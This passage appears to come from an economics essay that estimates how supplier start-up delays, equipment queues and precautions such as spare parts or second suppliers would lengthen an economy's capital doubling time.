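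Suppose an assembly plant depends on ten new supplier factories, each taking between three and nine months to start delivering, with every time in that range equally likely. The average supplier is ready after six months, but the slowest of the ten takes about eight and a half. The assembly plant has to wait for the slowest one, and until then the others have nobody to sell to. If this added two and a half months to a six-month lag throughout the economy, the doubling time would rise by about five weeks.

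The delays would be worse if a few suppliers had very serious trouble, as a few of the plants Merrow and colleagues studied evidently did. If one supplier in ten took two years, a plant with ten suppliers would have a 65 percent chance of depending on at least one that slow.

A boom would lengthen the wait for equipment. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and machine tools to be in short supply. But he leaves the time orders spend in a queue out of his lags, because a machine that nobody has begun to build ties up no capital. That is reasonable if the buyer can postpone the rest of the project until the machine is ready. But if a factory is complete except for its transformer, almost all of its capital sits idle until the transformer arrives.

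Companies could protect themselves against supplier delays by holding spare parts or paying for a second supplier. If that required 10 percent more capital throughout the economy, the doubling time with a half-year lag would rise from 1.2 to about 1.3 years. Waiting two years for the slowest supplier would instead raise it to 1.9 years, so these precautions would be well worth the money.
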